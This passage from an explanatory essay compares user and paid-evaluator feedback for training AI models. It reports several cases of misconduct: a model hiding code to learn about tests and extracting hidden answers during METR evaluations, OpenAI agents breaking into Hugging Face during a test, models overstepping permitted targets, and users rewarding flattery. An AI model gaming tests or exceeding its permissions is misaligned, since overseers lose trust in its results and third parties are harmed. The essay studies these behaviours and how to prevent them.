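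ArenaHard is a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Training on the arena data more than doubled the win rate on ArenaHard without raising MMLU scores or lowering them much. The organisers replied that a language model, not people, judges ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to a rating on the site. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings closely match the site's, with a reported correlation of 98.6%. But that figure comes from models that developers had not trained in this way, so it may not hold for the three models in this experiment.

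### Users compared with paid evaluators

Feedback clicks cost developers almost nothing, and they come from people who know what they wanted. Someone whose program still crashes can report it immediately, and OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Users also keep the prompts up to date. The share of non-English prompts on Chatbot Arena rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and a fixed set of prompts for paid evaluators would not have reflected that change.

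Developers can't tell users how to judge, though. They can require paid evaluators to look up facts and run code, and they can add hidden test questions and remove the work of people who do badly. They can also tell evaluators to value honesty over pleasantness, while users can reward whatever feels good. In the preference datasets discussed earlier, Arena voters rewarded unjustified agreement on moral and personal matters much more than HH-RLHF's paid evaluators did, which fits this difference. But the two groups saw different prompts and models, so the difference in judges doesn't explain the whole gap.

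The crowdworkers who missed most of the errors in assertive answers were paid, so payment alone doesn't make people careful. *Style Over Substance* (2025) compared crowdworkers, experts and language models as judges, and found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. When the judges rated accuracy separately from other qualities, the language models became noticeably better at catching errors, but the crowdworkers' judgements didn't improve significantly. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, evaluators became much more useful when they had to use a search engine and other tools.

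OpenAI's experience is weak evidence for the same conclusion. A few experienced testers sensed a problem that hadn't shown up in users' ratings, but they didn't identify it clearly enough to stop the release. User feedback is probably most useful for finding conversations that went badly, which instructed evaluators could then examine. A thumbs-up is much less informative, especially after personal advice, because users can give one to a flattering answer as well as a good one.

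### Cheating on automatic tests

Released models also game automatic tests, where flattery has no effect. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

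GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on METR's evaluation tasks. In one case, its intermediate submissions included hidden code that revealed information about the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated before, according to R&D World, and its estimate of the model's capabilities depended almost entirely on how it treated those attempts.

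| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The range is so wide partly because the longest tasks have the most influence on the estimate, and leaving out the attempts with cheating removed the data for several of those tasks. The spread therefore reflects where the cheating happened more than the share of attempts that involved it.

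METR also believes that its prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Because METR observed a finished model, its results can't show why the model learned to cheat. Faulty tests in training are an obvious possible cause, given Anthropic's experiment on production coding tasks, although the researchers set up that experiment to make cheating likely.

Developers have begun to publish their own measurements. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked. OpenAI then built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used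 in the released product, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so 0% of the time.

OpenAI designed the tasks to tempt the model, so neither figure is a rate for everyday use. A score of zero also doesn't rule out failure, since a model that overstepped in 3% of attempts would have about a 5% chance of completing 100 attempts without overstepping. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), in a revision published six days after the model's release, cautions that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. It advises readers to weigh the result alongside the failures that remain, the evidence that the model can recognise tests, and the limits of OpenAI's monitoring.

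The system card also has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in writing about how its work will be graded or rewarded. This is close to the knowledge that Cotra thought a model would need to play the training game. A model can think about how it will be graded and still answer honestly, so this reasoning doesn't prove that it is playing the game. The section also covers only reasoning that the model writes down.

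Better human feedback would do little about a faulty test, because the two usually measure different things. Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task passes the tests 30% of the time and a certain exploit passes them 90% of the time. If the reward for passing is 1, the exploit gets 0.6 more on average. Developers could add a human rating of the finished code and the model's explanation, but if evaluators rate the exploit and the honest attempt equally, the exploit keeps its whole advantage, and if they prefer a confident report of success, the advantage grows.

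Reviewers who read a full record of what the model did could catch some exploits. If they caught half, the penalty for each exploit caught would have to exceed 1.2 for honest work to receive more reward on average. If they caught a tenth, it would have to exceed 6, and the model could still learn to use the exploits they tend to miss. Developers can remove more of the incentive by repairing the test, for example by keeping the expected answers where the model can't reach them and preventing intermediate submissions from revealing anything about the final tests. They still need people to look for ways of passing the test without doing the work, which is a different job from rating answers.
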